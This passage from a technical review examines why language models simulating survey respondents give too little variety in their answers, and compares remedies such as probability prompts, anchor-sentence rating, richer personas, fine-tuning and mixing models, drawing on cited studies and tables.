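Most of the experiments involve choices, such as which of several gambles to take, so the effect may be larger or smaller on rating scales. The prompt format doesn't seem to cause the effect. The researchers left out the chat format that tuned models normally use, but adding it made those models' predictions worse.

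Personal details such as age, nationality and questionnaire results made hardly any difference to either the base or the tuned models. That offers little support for the idea that tuning makes models ignore personas, since the base models didn't benefit from them either. But this isn't a strong test, because the transcripts already contained the person's earlier choices, which were probably more informative than their age.

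Some post-training had the opposite effect. Centaur, a version of Llama, was trained on people's choices in an earlier set of experiments, including their mistakes, rather than on examples of ideal answers. It predicted behavior in new tasks 0.28 standard deviations better than its base model did, and this training raised the SimBench score of Llama 3.1 70B from 1.2 to 8.5.

### How much should answers vary with these personas?

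When a persona reveals little about someone's answer, the guesses with the smallest squared error stay close to the average. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) therefore treats the average answer for each kind of person as the right target for a language model. On this view, a good model should give narrow answers.

*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* reports narrowing in conventional statistical models on 14 questions from a Taiwanese election survey. A logistic regression given only demographic facts had a spread ratio of 0.38. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, was also given people's answers to 28 other questions and had a ratio of 0.72. We would expect the model with more information to have the higher ratio if narrowness comes from a lack of information, although the two methods differ in other ways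 too.

*The Limits of Simulated Societies* estimated how much spread its personas could justify. It grouped real respondents whose personas were identical apart from their exact age, and compared the differences between groups with the disagreement within them. A predictor that gave everyone their group's average would have a spread ratio of only 0.31. About a tenth of the variance in people's answers was therefore between personas, and the rest was among people with the same persona.

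With these personas, a model's ratings can have a correlation of at most about 0.31 with people's answers. By the earlier formula, if the averages are right, a model with that correlation has a squared error of 1.73 at the base model's spread ratio of 1.22, and 0.98 at the ratio of 0.59 after the supervised stage. The error is lowest, at 0.90, when the ratio is 0.31. For anyone who wants one guess per person, the supervised stage therefore removed mostly harmful variation and could have removed more.

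The comparison by country is less reassuring:

| Country | Best ratio from the persona alone | Version with survey training |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 0.35 | 0.87 |
| United States | 0.41 | 0.73 |
| Brazil | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Indonesia | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Kenya | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Ethiopia | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| Nigeria | 0.31 | 0.11 |

In nine of the 12 countries, the model's answers varied more than the personas could justify, and in Britain they varied two and a half times as much as justified. Such a model's answers vary too little to reproduce the population, but too much to be the best predictions about individuals. The model must be exaggerating the differences between kinds of people or responding to details that don't matter.

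In Kenya, Ethiopia and Nigeria, the model's answers varied less than the information in the personas warranted. Ethiopian personas were among the most informative, yet the model gave nearly identical answers for Ethiopians, which a lack of information can't explain.

The study concludes that the model discards differences it could have predicted, but the best ratio depends on how errors are scored. It is 0.31 for squared error, which rewards small adjustments such as predicting 2.1 for one group and 2.6 for another. A model that must give whole numbers, and that was trained to prefer people's exact answers, benefits less from such adjustments. If 1 is the most common answer in both groups, guessing 1 for everybody gives the most exact matches. This probably happened with the question about wife-beating, where knowing how much people valued self-expression improved the best exact guess by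 only 0.1 points.

This objection weakens the case against the model in those three countries, but it doesn't support the best-guess explanation in general. If models were making careful guesses, their spread should follow how much the personas reveal about each question, and GPT-4o's doesn't. The best ratio is 0.36 for whether men make better political leaders and 0.30 for confidence in the government, but GPT-4o's ratios were 1.00 and 0.49.

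### Would random sampling bring the spread back?

Greedy decoding could make any model look narrower than it is. If a model's most likely rating for every persona is 4, with a probability of 40%, greedy decoding returns 4 every time. Sampling at a temperature of 1.0, which draws answers according to the model's own probabilities, would also return the other ratings.

*The Limits of Simulated Societies* raised the temperature from 0 to 1.0 in two models that had gone through DPO on survey answers, and found hardly any hidden variety. The Tulu model's spread ratio rose from 0.50 to 0.51 and the Qwen model's from 0.62 to 0.65, while their Wasserstein distances stayed about the same.

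Only 3.7% of the Tulu model's answers changed at a temperature of 1.0, so it must have given its top answers an average probability of about 96%, but those answers were right 58% of the time. The Qwen model gave its top answers about 93% and was right 53% of the time. A well-calibrated forecaster who is right 58% of the time should be about 58% sure on average.

This overconfidence distinguishes the two explanations better than the spread ratio does. The study argues that a model trained to predict answers will drift toward the average answer for each persona, but that happens when training minimizes squared error. The usual training loss for language models instead favors matching the share of people who give each answer, so random draws from a well-trained model should vary as much as people's answers do. A best guess is narrow only because the model is asked for one answer, which gives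 it no reason to be nearly certain.

The temperature test covered only the two models with survey training, so greedy decoding may still explain some of the narrowness of the ordinary Tulu versions. However, *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) offers similar evidence about models without survey training. It combined 20 opinion questions with five personas each and collected 50 answers for each combination. All 50 answers were the same in 57 of the 100 combinations, and one answer came up more than 90% of the time in 80 of them.

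The same study also gave a model the distribution it should draw from. When the target was 70% 5s and 30% 4s, the model answered 5 all 200 times. Across six targets that called for varied answers, the most common one came up 98.7% of the time on average. The prompt contained the exact shares, so lack of information can't be the reason. The model seems to have responded as if the instruction described one right answer, which we might expect from training on examples of good replies.

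### Two other explanations

#### An average of many writers

An early explanation for narrow ratings involved neither alignment tuning nor a reasonable best guess. In *Large Language Models for Psycholinguistic Plausibility Pretesting*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2024) had models rate the plausibility of sentences from 1 to 7, including implausible ones such as "The cleaner ate the book." They collected 20 ratings per sentence from each model. Even at a temperature of 1.5, ratings from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 varied far less than people's.

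Amouyal and colleagues suggested that because models learn from many people's writing, each rating might be like an average of several people's ratings. The average of *N* independent ratings has the same mean as a single rating, but its standard deviation is smaller by a factor of √*N*. A spread ratio of 0.5 would mean that each answer averaged four people's ratings, while Nigeria's 0.11 would mean about 83.

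They offered this as a possible explanation but didn't test it. Later evidence counts against it. The Llama base model also learned from many people's writing, yet its answers varied more than people's. Averaging also shouldn't change the mean, but GPT-4o's constant answer of 1 on wife-beating was far below the Kenyan average. And a model that learns to predict text from many writers learns how often they write each thing, rather than their average.

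#### Reluctance to answer

Another possibility is that safety training makes models avoid sensitive or extreme answers. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* tested this by finding the pattern of internal activity linked to refusing requests and removing it from the model.

| Model | Spread ratio before | Spread ratio after | Change in exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 120B | 0.85 | 0.90 | −6.1 points |
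| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.84 | 0.76 | −0.1 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.67 | 0.45 | −2.3 points |

The spread rose slightly in one model and fell in the other two, so a tendency to refuse is not a general cause of narrow answers. The test is much weaker evidence about alignment tuning as a whole, because removing the refusal pattern leaves nearly everything else from supervised fine-tuning and preference training in place, and may also damage the model.

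Before the change, two of the three models gave more spread-out answers than the random forest. The study suggests that language models may therefore preserve diversity better, but some of the extra variety was clearly wrong. On whether Taiwan should move toward independence or unification, the unmodified gpt-oss had a spread ratio of 1.24, compared with 0.69 for the random forest. The three language models matched 23% of people's answers on average, while the random forest matched 56%.

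The models also had an unusual advantage in this study because the prompt showed how the population had answered each question. That may be why their ratios were fairly high, and it makes those ratios hard to compare with ratios from other surveys.

### Two kinds of missing variety

People with different personas tend to answer differently, and people with the same persona also disagree with each other. A realistic set of answers needs both kinds of variety. In the World Values Survey test, disagreement among people with the same persona makes up about nine tenths of the human variance.

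The version with survey training produces almost none of that second kind, since it gives nearly the same answer every time it sees a persona. A best guess would also leave it out, which is why losing it harms accuracy so little. But tuning better explains why models don't produce it even when instructed to, and why the probabilities behind their answers are much less realistic than a base model's.

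Differences between personas are sometimes too large. In Britain, they accounted for about six times as much variance in the model's answers as in people's. This made up for most of the missing disagreement and produced a ratio of 0.87, which looks almost right. A researcher would find plenty of variety among the synthetic Britons, but would greatly overestimate how well someone's age, religion and values predict their opinions. Stereotyping would produce that pattern, but a cautious guess or a general loss of variety would not.

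In Nigeria, the variance between personas was only about an eighth of the variance between people. Training is the most likely cause there, because the base model showed no gap between the two groups of countries and each round of supervised or survey training widened it. Comparing the full probabilities of every version, using the same prompt, would give firmer evidence. Until then, part of the apparent loss could come from how researchers question a base model.

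## Can the missing spread be restored, and at what cost?

Several methods restore much of the missing spread, but the extra variety rarely reflects real differences between people. Asking a model for probabilities instead of one rating barely reduces accuracy, but fine-tuning two models on human answers made them worse at telling people apart, even though it widened the spread of their ratings.

### Random noise as a yardstick

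Anyone who knows the human standard deviation can match it by adding random numbers to a model's answers. Suppose the averages are right, the spread ratio is 0.5 and the person-level correlation is 0.2. If the human variance is set to 1, the model's variance is 0.25, so adding noise with a variance of 0.75 raises the spread ratio to 1. But the mean squared error rises from 1.05 to 1.80, because the noise adds its whole variance to the error. The correlation falls to 0.1, because the standard deviation of the answers doubles without adding any information about people.

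Adding noise can restore the spread of ratings, but it corrects other errors, such as wrong averages, only by luck. If people fall into two opposing camps, bell-shaped noise produces the same standard deviation but a single hump instead of two. Adding noise separately to each answer also weakens the relationships between a person's answers to different questions.

Results from the Columbia digital twins suggest that randomness makes predictions of how people differ less accurate. Ahn and colleagues found that at a temperature of 0, GPT-4.1 with full personas explained 4.4% of the variance in how people differed from the average, but only 3.1% at the higher default temperature. A useful remedy should therefore do something that noise can't, such as correcting the shape of the distribution or identifying who gives unusual answers.

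### Rating from text

Maier and colleagues blamed the narrow ratings in their shopping surveys on the request for a bare number. Their alternative, semantic similarity rating, has the model answer in words and calculates the rating separately:

1. The model takes on a shopper's persona, looks at the product and writes a brief reply about how likely it is to buy.
2. Another model turns the reply into an embedding. It does the same for five anchor sentences, one for each point on the scale, which run from an unlikely purchase through indifference to a likely one.
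3. A program measures the cosine similarity between the reply and each anchor, which is higher when their meanings are closer.
4. The program converts the five similarities into probabilities:

probability of a rating = (similarity to its anchor − lowest similarity) / sum of these differences for all five ratings

Suppose the similarities to anchors 1 to 5 are 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.65. Subtracting the lowest leaves 0, 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.15. Dividing these by their sum, 0.50, gives probabilities of 0, 10, 20, 40 and 30%. Without the subtraction, the probabilities would be almost equal, at 17 to 23%, because sentences about buying a product all have fairly similar embeddings.

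The subtraction always gives one rating a probability of zero. The researchers wrote six sets of anchors and averaged the results, which can raise that probability above zero. They then averaged over all the synthetic shoppers to get the predicted distribution for the product.

They compared this method with a simpler one, in which the same model converts the written reply to a whole-number rating. The table shows the results for the 57 surveys, where people's average rating was 4.0.

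| Model and method | Average rating | Share of attainable correlation | Similarity to people's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, model chooses a number | 3.67 | 85% | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o, anchor sentences | 3.77 | 90% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, model chooses a number | 3.33 | 92% | 0.59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, anchor sentences | 3.51 | 91% | 0.80 |

With direct ratings, similarity had been only 0.26 for GPT-4o and 0.39 for Gemini. The ranking of products also improved. Part of the gain in similarity comes from better averages rather than wider spread.

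When the model wrote a reply first and then chose the number itself, the ratings stayed narrow unless the prompt included examples of which remarks deserved which rating. This weakens the argument that asking for a bare number was the whole problem.

The anchor method also creates spread without any disagreement between shoppers. In the worked example, one reply produces a distribution with a standard deviation of 0.94. If a thousand shoppers all gave that reply, the predicted distribution would be just as wide. The method may be right to treat an ambiguous remark as a probable 4 or 5, but a realistic distribution doesn't prove that the personas hold different views.

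Some of the spread also comes from exaggerated differences between products. The standard deviation of the 57 products' average ratings was 0.31 for GPT-4o and 0.42 for Gemini, but no more than about 0.2 for people. Maier and colleagues suggest this exaggeration could make good and bad ideas easier to separate. But it would also make a company overestimate how much more popular one idea is than another.

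#### Better distributions with a worse ranking

Dropping the personas made the distributions even more realistic. With no age, income or other facts in the prompt, Gemini's similarity rose to 0.91 and its average rating to 3.94, close to the human 4.0. But its share of the attainable correlation fell from 91% to 16%, and reached only 50% even with the best of the six anchor sets. Gemini rated nearly every product highly, as the human participants did, but its ratings had lost most of their ability to predict which products the participants liked more.

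The anchor method had a similar but smaller drawback when GPT-4o read a description of each product instead of seeing the slide. Compared with direct ratings, it raised similarity from 0.36 to 0.84 but lowered the share of the attainable correlation from 90% to 83%.

The researchers adjusted the anchors by hand on the same 57 surveys, so the results may be worse on other surveys. In one further test, they wrote new anchors for a question about how relevant each product was. Gemini reached a similarity of 0.81 and 82% of the attainable correlation. The simpler method ranked the products better, at 91%, but its similarity was only 0.62.

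They also trained a conventional statistical model on half of the surveys and tested it on the other half. It reached 65% of the attainable correlation and a similarity of 0.80, compared with 88% and 0.88 for GPT-4o with anchors. For similarity, the pooled distribution of answers from the other surveys would be a harder baseline to beat. It would probably score very well because people's average ratings hardly differed between products, but it couldn't rank the products.

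### Asking for probabilities

A more direct remedy is to ask the model how likely the person is to choose each answer. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, tested this on 10 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, and 16 from the World Values Survey. They gave four models the demographic profiles of real respondents, about 100 per question. They asked for a single answer in one prompt and a probability for every option in another.

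The table shows the two models that always gave usable replies. For the probability prompt, the model's guess about a person is the option with the highest probability.

| Survey and model | Exact matches, single answer | Exact matches, probabilities | Divergence, single answer | Divergence, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.3% | 58.9% | 0.082 | 0.017 |
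| General Social Survey, Llama 3.3 70B | 56.9% | 58.2% | 0.072 | 0.016 |
| World Values Survey, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.6% | 27.7% | 0.274 | 0.037 |
| World Values Survey, Llama 3.3 70B | 24.9% | 26.7% | 0.293 | 0.046 |

The Jensen–Shannon divergence from people's answers fell by about 80% or more in every row, and exact matches rose slightly. Accuracy didn't fall because the researchers could use different numbers to predict the population and the individual. They added up the probabilities for the population and took the most likely answer for each person.

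Smaller models often failed to follow the format. Llama 3.1 8B gave unusable replies to 57% of the probability prompts for the American survey and 85% of those for the World Values Survey, where Claude Haiku 4.5 failed on 40%. If each failure counts as a wrong prediction, Llama's exact matches on the American survey drop from 51% to 22%.

Even the best models didn't get much better at predicting individuals' answers. A simple table of the most common answer among people with similar demographics matched 58.9% of answers in the American survey and 38.8% in the World Values Survey. The models' full probabilities also scored worse than the table's under a proper scoring rule.

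#### The right total from the wrong groups

The probability prompt didn't stop models from exaggerating differences between groups. Chen and colleagues measured how much of the variance in answers a characteristic such as political views explains. In the American data, this share was typically 8 percentage points higher for Claude Sonnet than for people when the model gave single answers, and 10 points higher when it gave probabilities. For confidence in banks, political views explained about 1.5% of the variance in people's answers and up to about 67% in the models' answers.

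Exaggerated differences between groups can offset too little disagreement within them, as with the synthetic Britons discussed earlier. The pooled distribution would look realistic, but anyone using it to study political divisions would greatly overestimate polarization.

#### Is it better not to simulate people at all?

Researchers at Prolific, a company that recruits survey participants, surveyed 996 Americans about politics and consumer choices and asked language models to reproduce the results. According to Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study*, simulating the participants one by one from demographic personas produced roughly three times as much distributional error as asking once for the overall distribution, with no information about any participant.

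Asking for probabilities for each persona instead of one forced answer cut the error by 35% to 48%. If that reduction applies to the tripled error, the remaining error would still be 1.6 to 2 times that of the single request. Reweighting the groups to match the population didn't remove the remaining error, and no method was as accurate as a second human sample.

#### What does drawing answers cost?

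A researcher who needs one answer per synthetic respondent can have a program draw it from the stated probabilities. This is more reliable than asking the model to draw it, because models often can't follow a distribution even when the prompt provides it.

*The Limits of Simulated Societies* tested GPT-4o on the question of whether wife-beating is justifiable. When asked for a direct answer, the model gave 1 for everyone. Drawing answers from the distribution it stated restored the spread but lowered accuracy by 12 points.

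A drop of about that size is hard to avoid on such a question. Always answering 1 matched 79% of people. If the remaining 21% were spread evenly over the other nine answers, random draws from the true distribution would match about 63%, 16 points lower. Most of the drop could therefore come from replacing the most common answer with a random draw, so it doesn't mean that GPT-4o stated a bad distribution.

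A related approach asks the model for several possible answers, each with a probability. *Verbalized Sampling*, the paper on typicality bias discussed earlier, proposes this for stories, jokes and other free text, which have too many possible answers to list. On a five-point scale, the model can list every answer, so the approach amounts to asking for the whole distribution. On a scale from 0 to 100, five answers would leave out most of the scale, so asking for the probability of each ten-point range would probably work better.

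### Richer personas

Giving a model more detail about each person could, in principle, make its answers both more varied and more accurate. Better information can raise the person-level correlation between the model's answers and people's actual answers, and the spread that minimizes squared error increases with that correlation.

The Columbia twins gained some of this benefit. The table shows how much of people's general tendencies and particular views each persona captured, according to Ahn and colleagues. The figures are percentage points of the variance in how people differ from the average.

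| Persona given to GPT-4.1 | General tendency captured | Particular views captured |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Demographics | 0.0 | 3.1 |
| Full record of about 500 answers | 1.6 | 4.3 |

The full record helped with both general tendencies and particular views, but the estimated totals available were 13.4 points for the former and 47.8 for the latter. Most of the missing personal differences were not recovered.

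Interviews may contain more useful detail than survey answers. In Prolific's study, adding each participant's interview transcript to the persona halved the loss of variance. According to Research Live, the distributions still had a larger error than the result of the single request with no personal information, so the wider spread evidently didn't correct everything else that was wrong with them.

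*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* shows how much simulated answers depend on whether the persona contains the relevant fact. The pre-test used the Baltimore Area Survey, which asks residents of Baltimore and the surrounding county about local life. GPT-4.1 played 1,271 people who took the survey in 2025, with 258 of each person's answers in the prompt.

Six of the questions the model answered, about difficulties with transport, were repeated from the 2025 survey, and the prompt already contained the person's answers to them. The model copied every valid answer exactly. Its distributions passed a statistical comparison with the 2026 survey on all six, because people's answers had barely changed. On 22 other questions, which the 2025 survey hadn't asked in the same form, its distributions passed on only two. On one question it failed, about how often people walk, the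 model answered "a few times a week" for 85% of people, while 16% of the real respondents chose that answer.

A detailed persona can restore realistic variety when it contains the person's answer or something close to it. But a model that copies a known answer adds no new information, and hundreds of facts about other subjects may help very little.

### Fine-tuning on human answers

Fine-tuning changes the model itself. Ahn and colleagues examined two models that other researchers had trained on answers from the Twin-2K-500 panel. The GPT-4.1 version was trained to reproduce participants' earlier answers and then predicted their behavior in the new Columbia experiments. The GPT-4.1 mini version was trained on responses from 500 people and answered questions from the panel's own surveys.

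| | GPT-4.1 before | GPT-4.1 after | GPT-4.1 mini before | GPT-4.1 mini after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread ratio | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Particular views captured (percentage points) | 4.31 | 1.71 | 5.67 | 0.52 |
| Correlation of item means with people's | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Average error in item means, out of 100 | 8.6 | 20.3 | 11.5 | 11.8 |

Fine-tuning almost fixed GPT-4.1's spread ratio but removed more than half of what the model could predict about particular views. The fine-tuned model captured slightly more of people's general tendencies, up from 1.6 points to 2.2, but these tendencies make up a small share of how people differ.

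The earlier formula gives a rough estimate of the added error. If the averages were perfect, the squared error would rise from about 1.13 to 1.58 times that of giving everyone the average answer. The averages also got worse, so the actual increase was larger.

Tuning made GPT-4.1's averages less accurate partly because of how the tuned model replied. Peng and colleagues, who trained it, reported that it followed instructions less well. When they forced its replies into a fixed format, the average error in the item means was only 9.5, compared with 8.7 for the untuned model at its default temperature. But with the fixed format, the tuned model still explained less of the variance in how people differed from the average, 1.9% compared with 3.1% for the untuned model.

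A larger project suggests that fine-tuned models may learn particular studies rather than how people differ in general. Ahn and colleagues tested a model that had gone through supervised fine-tuning on 170 social science experiments:

| Model | Variance explained, training studies | Variance explained, 40 new studies |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 7.6% | 0.7% |
| Preference training (DPO) | 3.7% | 1.8% |
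| GPT-4o mini, no survey training | 1.5% | 1.8% |

The tuned models did much better than GPT-4o mini on the studies they were trained on, but no better on new ones. GPT-4o mini is a different base model, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tuning. The supervised model's sharp drop in performance from the training studies to the new ones is better evidence, because the same model was tested on both.

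#### A test registered in advance

The Baltimore study's results are more favorable to fine-tuning. The researchers recorded GPT-4.1's predictions for the 22 questions before the 2026 survey of 1,161 people began, so their answers couldn't have been in the model's training data. Ten of the questions had also appeared in the 2024 survey, but the results were similar without them. The researchers also tested two versions of GPT-4.1, each fine-tuned on answers from only 85 people in the 2024 or 2025 survey.

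On a scale from 0 to 1, the average variance was 0.06 for the untuned model, 0.09 for both tuned models and 0.10 for people. Measured by standard deviation, the models' spread rose from roughly 77% to 95% of the human spread. The tuned models also better predicted which questions would divide people. The rank correlation between predicted and real variances rose from 0.31 to 0.44 and 0.43 for the two tuned models, although with only 22 questions, chance could explain a difference that large.

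The tuned models ranked the questions' averages about as well as the originals, with correlations of 0.69 and 0.64, compared with 0.71 before tuning. Training on earlier rounds of the same survey may have preserved this accuracy, whereas the Columbia experiments were quite unlike the surveys GPT-4.1 had trained on.

Better variances didn't make the whole distributions realistic. Fine-tuning roughly halved the largest gap between the model's cumulative distribution and people's on a question about finding an equivalent home. On a question about how many neighbors people knew by name, it increased the gap from 0.34 to 0.42 and 0.53.

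The Baltimore results are compatible with those from the digital twins. The model played people from the 2025 survey, but a separate sample answered in 2026. The researchers could therefore compare averages, variances and groups, but not a synthetic respondent's answers with those of the person it played. If fine-tuning had erased information about individuals, this comparison could easily have missed it.

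### Mixing in a second model

*The Limits of Simulated Societies* also tried mixing answers from two models. The main one was the survey-trained Tulu model, which was accurate but narrow. For each respondent, a program used Tulu's answer with 95% probability and Qwen 3.5 9B's answer otherwise. Qwen is a post-trained chat model that hadn't been trained on the survey, though the study calls it "unaligned".

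The researcher chose the 95% setting on a fifth of the data and tested it on the other 8,005 answers.

| | Tulu alone | With 5% Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Exact matches | 58.3% | 57.0% |
| Average gap in points | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Spread ratio, all countries | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Spread ratio, Nigeria | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Spread ratio, Indonesia | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.54 | 0.51 |

Replacing so few answers can have a large effect because the standard deviation depends more on how far the new answers are from the rest than on how many there are. Suppose Tulu answers 1 for everyone on a ten-point scale and the second model answers 5. Switching 5% of the answers raises the standard deviation from zero to 0.87. That looks like disagreement, but the respondents who get a 5 are chosen at random.

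Mixing is therefore close to adding noise. Qwen did receive the personas, so its answers could contain some useful information, but alone it matched only 39% of people. Replacing 5% of Tulu's answers with Qwen's improved the distributions slightly and reduced exact matches by about as much as we would expect from using less accurate answers.

The small share of Qwen answers is a simpler explanation for Nigeria's ratio of 0.36 than the study's interpretation, which is that mixing cannot recover the missing variety. The Wasserstein distance stayed about the same when the share rose to 20%, so a stronger mixture could probably have widened the answers further without making the distributions worse. It would also have reduced exact matches to about 54%, and the extra variety would still not have shown which Nigerians held which views.

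### Choosing a remedy for the task

The same probabilities can be used to estimate a population's answers and to predict one person's, but in different ways. For one person, the median answer gives the highest expected accuracy, and drawing an answer at random doesn't improve the prediction.

To estimate results for a population, the researcher can average everyone's probabilities without choosing individual answers, as text-based rating does. These methods suit a company that wants to know what share of shoppers would definitely buy a product, provided it has checked the method on similar products with real customers. If only the overall result matters, Prolific's study suggests trying to ask the model directly for the population's distribution before building hundreds of personas.

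Comparisons between groups need their own check against human data. Chen and colleagues examined how often a company would choose the wrong group if it used Claude Sonnet's single answers to find the one with the strongest view on a question. The company would have been wrong in 50% of the American comparisons and 72% of those from the World Values Survey. On whether people or the government should take more responsibility for providing for everyone, the largest gap between education levels was under 5 percentage points among human respondents and 74 points in the model's answers. Adding spread within each group wouldn't correct the model's exaggerated gap.

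Some researchers need a complete artificial dataset, with one row of answers per respondent. Drawing each answer separately from the model's probabilities for that question can give every question the right distribution, but two answers from the same person would then be related only as far as the persona predicts both. If people who distrust banks also tend to distrust the courts for reasons the persona doesn't mention, the dataset would lose that link. To preserve it, the model would have to predict each answer from the person's earlier answers as well as the persona.

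Predicting individuals' answers requires more relevant information, and the most promising addition to a persona is the person's earlier answers on closely related subjects. Noise, mixing and random draws usually make these predictions worse. If other people have already answered the question, a conventional model can learn directly from their answers. In the American survey, a logistic regression using only demographics matched 62.2% of answers, compared with 58.9% for the best language model.
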